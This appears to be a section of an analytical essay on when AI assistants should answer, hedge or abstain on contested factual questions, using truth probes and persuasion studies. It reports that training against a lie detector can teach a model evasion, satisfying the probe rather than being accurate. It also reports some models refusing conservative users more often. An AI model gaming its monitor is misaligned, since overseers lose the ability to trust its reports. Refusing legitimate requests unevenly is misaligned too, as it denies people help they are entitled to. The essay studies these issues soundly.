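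An internal truth signal can be used **as a check on each answer**, as in the worked example, and this can justify answering questions on which the model would otherwise abstain. Using Terven and colleagues' judge this way on trivia let the assistant answer more questions with fewer errors. But to find *a* and *b* on a contested topic, the developer needs a set of the model's answers on that topic, graded as right or wrong. Those grades also give the model's accuracy, *q*, so the developer can check whether the model needs a probe before validating one.

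Developers can also use a probe as a training target by rewarding a model for answers that the probe scores as true. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* at the interpretability company Goodfire. They had Gemma 3 12B write long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web search. They trained probes to predict Gemini's labels, then used the probes to flag doubtful claims and to reward Gemma for retracting or correcting them.

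The full system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the improvement came from flagging claims and inserting corrections as the model wrote. Without the flags, the trained model made only 10 percent fewer false claims than the original. It made about 63 checkable claims per answer, the same as the original, so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims.

A model trained with a probe may learn to satisfy the probe instead of being accurate. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector could produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which the training could not alter, and saw no sign of evasion, though they acknowledge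 that longer training might change this. After such training, a high score from the same probe is weaker evidence than before, so the developer should measure the model's accuracy again with independent grades. A rise in accuracy above the threshold would justify answering.

Measured accuracy can justify answering without a probe. If doctors grade 500 of an assistant's answers about vaccines and find 480 right, its accuracy is 96 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 points. That is enough to justify answering even if a wrong answer does 9 times as much harm as a right one does good. The sample must include questions that the assistant currently declines, since models tend to decline harder ones. NPR's test of foreign propaganda, a small example of this approach, found that chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives. That would put them right at the threshold for answering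 if every failure did 3 times as much harm as a success did good, although the "muddled" answers among the failures probably did less harm than that.

### The case for answering

People who favour answering argue that abstention is not neutral, because it leaves falsehoods unchallenged and can make a settled question look open. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) similarly argues that an assistant that tried never to persuade anyone would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. The paper holds that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people.

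Experiments suggest that a model's answers can correct false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a model. When the model argued against the theory, average belief fell 12 points from about 55 on a 100-point scale. In earlier studies of this kind, people who talked to a model about something unrelated hardly changed their minds. Declining to discuss the theory probably has a similar effect.

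But in the same experiments, belief rose by 14 points when the researchers told the model to argue *for* the theory. Participants also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and its information as newer. An assistant's ability to change minds is therefore a benefit only if the assistant is right, so the case for answering still depends on accuracy.

Other results favour answering. In a further experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. This cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds but hardly changed its success in debunking them. A correction straight after a misleading conversation also brought belief in the conspiracy theory below its starting level. These models had been told to mislead, so the experiments measure the harm a dishonest assistant could do. An honest assistant that makes a mistake would probably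 be less persuasive, because it would not be choosing its evidence to support a falsehood.

The harm from abstaining also depends on where the user goes next. In NPR's test, search engines left falsehoods unchallenged more often than chatbots did. A user who turns to a search engine after a chatbot abstains might therefore get a worse answer, which would make *d* positive and lower the threshold. But if the user asks a doctor instead, the answer may well be better.

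### The case for abstaining

Three concerns favor abstaining: a single model's errors reach many people, somebody has to decide what counts as true, and models are very persuasive.

Anthropic's constitution includes the number of people Claude reaches among the reasons for it to be wary of promoting its own views. Reach matters if the harm from wrong answers grows faster than the number of people. One parent who wrongly avoids a vaccine puts one child at risk, but if a whole town does so, the disease can spread. The number of users doesn't by itself change the threshold for answering, because if a million people ask a question instead of one, the expected benefit of a right answer and the expected harm of a wrong one both grow a millionfold. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake, unlike a thousand doctors, though a developer who discovers the mistake can fix it for everyone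 at once.

The worry about who decides is harder to answer. Prasad and colleagues trained their probes on Gemini's labels of what was false, so the probes would also learn Gemini's mistakes. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* compares the problem to that of Wikipedia's editors, who must decide which positions to exclude as "fringe", but describes it as more complex for AI systems because they must respond to any question a user asks.

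But abstaining still requires judgment, because somebody has to decide which topics are too contested to discuss. The assistant may also apply the policy unevenly. In Timoneda's test on abortion, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral all refused conservative users significantly more often than others. A developer who labels vaccine claims using medical evidence can at least publish the labels and let people challenge them.

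The evidence on persuasion is strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people could change British participants' views on policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them. The debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

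The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent.

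The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Users therefore can't be expected to catch an assistant's errors themselves, which removes a safeguard that might otherwise have supported answering. In the threshold rule, *c* is higher than it would be if users could catch them.

There are good replies to this objection too. The models were trying to persuade people, in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a short factual answer is much less forceful. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after 5 to 10 months. They don't conclude that models should stay silent, but argue that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy the models.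 They also argue that the effect on public knowledge depends on what AI replaces, since much political advocacy is already misleading.

On balance, an assistant's persuasiveness is a reason to require higher accuracy before it answers and to keep its answers short. But it doesn't justify abstaining when the assistant's accuracy is already well above the threshold, because the assistant will then mostly spread correct information.

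### Answering with evidence and stated uncertainty

Besides answering outright or abstaining, the assistant can answer, give its evidence and say how sure it is. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" doesn't account for responses that hedge, omit doubtful details or ask the user a question.

A hedged answer is usually worth a little less than a plain one when it is right, and does less harm when it is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a right hedged answer scores 0.8 and a wrong one scores −1, while a wrong plain answer still scores −3. A hedged answer is better than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 1/1.8, or 56 percent. A plain answer is better than a hedged one only above 91 percent, so the assistant should hedge when the chance is between 56 and 91 percent.

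If the assistant in the worked example can hedge, it no longer needs to abstain at 70 percent accuracy, because hedged answers to all 1,000 questions are worth 0.8 × 700 − 300 = 260. With the strong probe, the best policy is to hedge on the 620 passed answers and abstain on the rest, which is worth 0.8 × 560 − 60 = 388. The probe now adds 128, compared with 380 when the assistant could only answer plainly or abstain. A developer can get much of the apparent benefit of a truth signal by letting the assistant express doubt.

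These gains depend on the hedge being accurate and on people reading it. Meta AI's caveat in NPR's test came too late in the answer to help a hurried reader. A model's stated confidence can also be far from its accuracy, although Miao and Ungar reduced that gap in mathematics by using an internal estimate. Adjusting stated confidence may be a better use for an internal signal than deciding whether to answer, because an error would make the confidence somewhat wrong instead of leaving the user without an answer. But if the signal shares the model's errors, the assistant will still state high confidence in popular falsehoods.

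Giving evidence isn't a complete safeguard either. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. True evidence can also mislead. Even in the conversations with the most accurate claims, the models in Costello and colleagues' study raised belief in conspiracy theories by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out context. An assistant therefore needs to give the evidence that best represents everything known on the question, and the user needs to be able to check it. For the vaccine question, one sentence with the answer and one describing the large studies would help more than a list of 37 claims.

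### Applying the rule to contested topics

The rule works best on **questions that evidence has settled**, because developers can grade answers about vaccines or the cause of climate change against that evidence. If an assistant is right often enough, it should answer plainly, whether or not anyone has found a truth direction in it. Abstaining also does the most harm on these questions, which further lowers the threshold for answering. A probe could still help with less familiar claims within a topic, such as one about a particular vaccine ingredient, where the model may be less accurate. The developer would need to measure the probe's likelihood ratio on vaccine myths, not on statements about where cities are.

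When evidence hasn't settled a question, nobody can grade an answer such as "drought caused the Bronze Age collapse", so the developer can't find the model's accuracy or the probe's likelihood ratio for claims like this. Historians can, however, check the claim that "historians disagree about the main cause". If an assistant describes the competing explanations and the evidence for each, its answer can be right or wrong, and the threshold applies to that answer. A high probe score for one of the explanations would not justify presenting it as fact.

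The rule doesn't apply to disputes of value, such as whether abortion should be legal, because there is no probability of being right to estimate. The choice between giving a verdict and fairly describing the arguments has to depend on other considerations, such as whether people on different sides can trust the assistant.

Assistants already help with most political requests. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, declined only 1 to 10 percent of the test requests. Most of the systems in Timoneda's test did withhold their own verdicts, but a truth signal can't supply those.

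**Events too recent for reliable sources.** If the first reports of an explosion are wrong, the model will probably repeat the error and the probe will probably pass it, as in the example where the probe passed 70 percent of the errors. Developers could estimate the assistant's accuracy by testing it on the first reports of past events whose causes later became clear. They would probably find that it can safely report who has accused whom, but should not yet name a culprit. Once investigators publish their findings, developers can grade its answers about the cause in the usual way.
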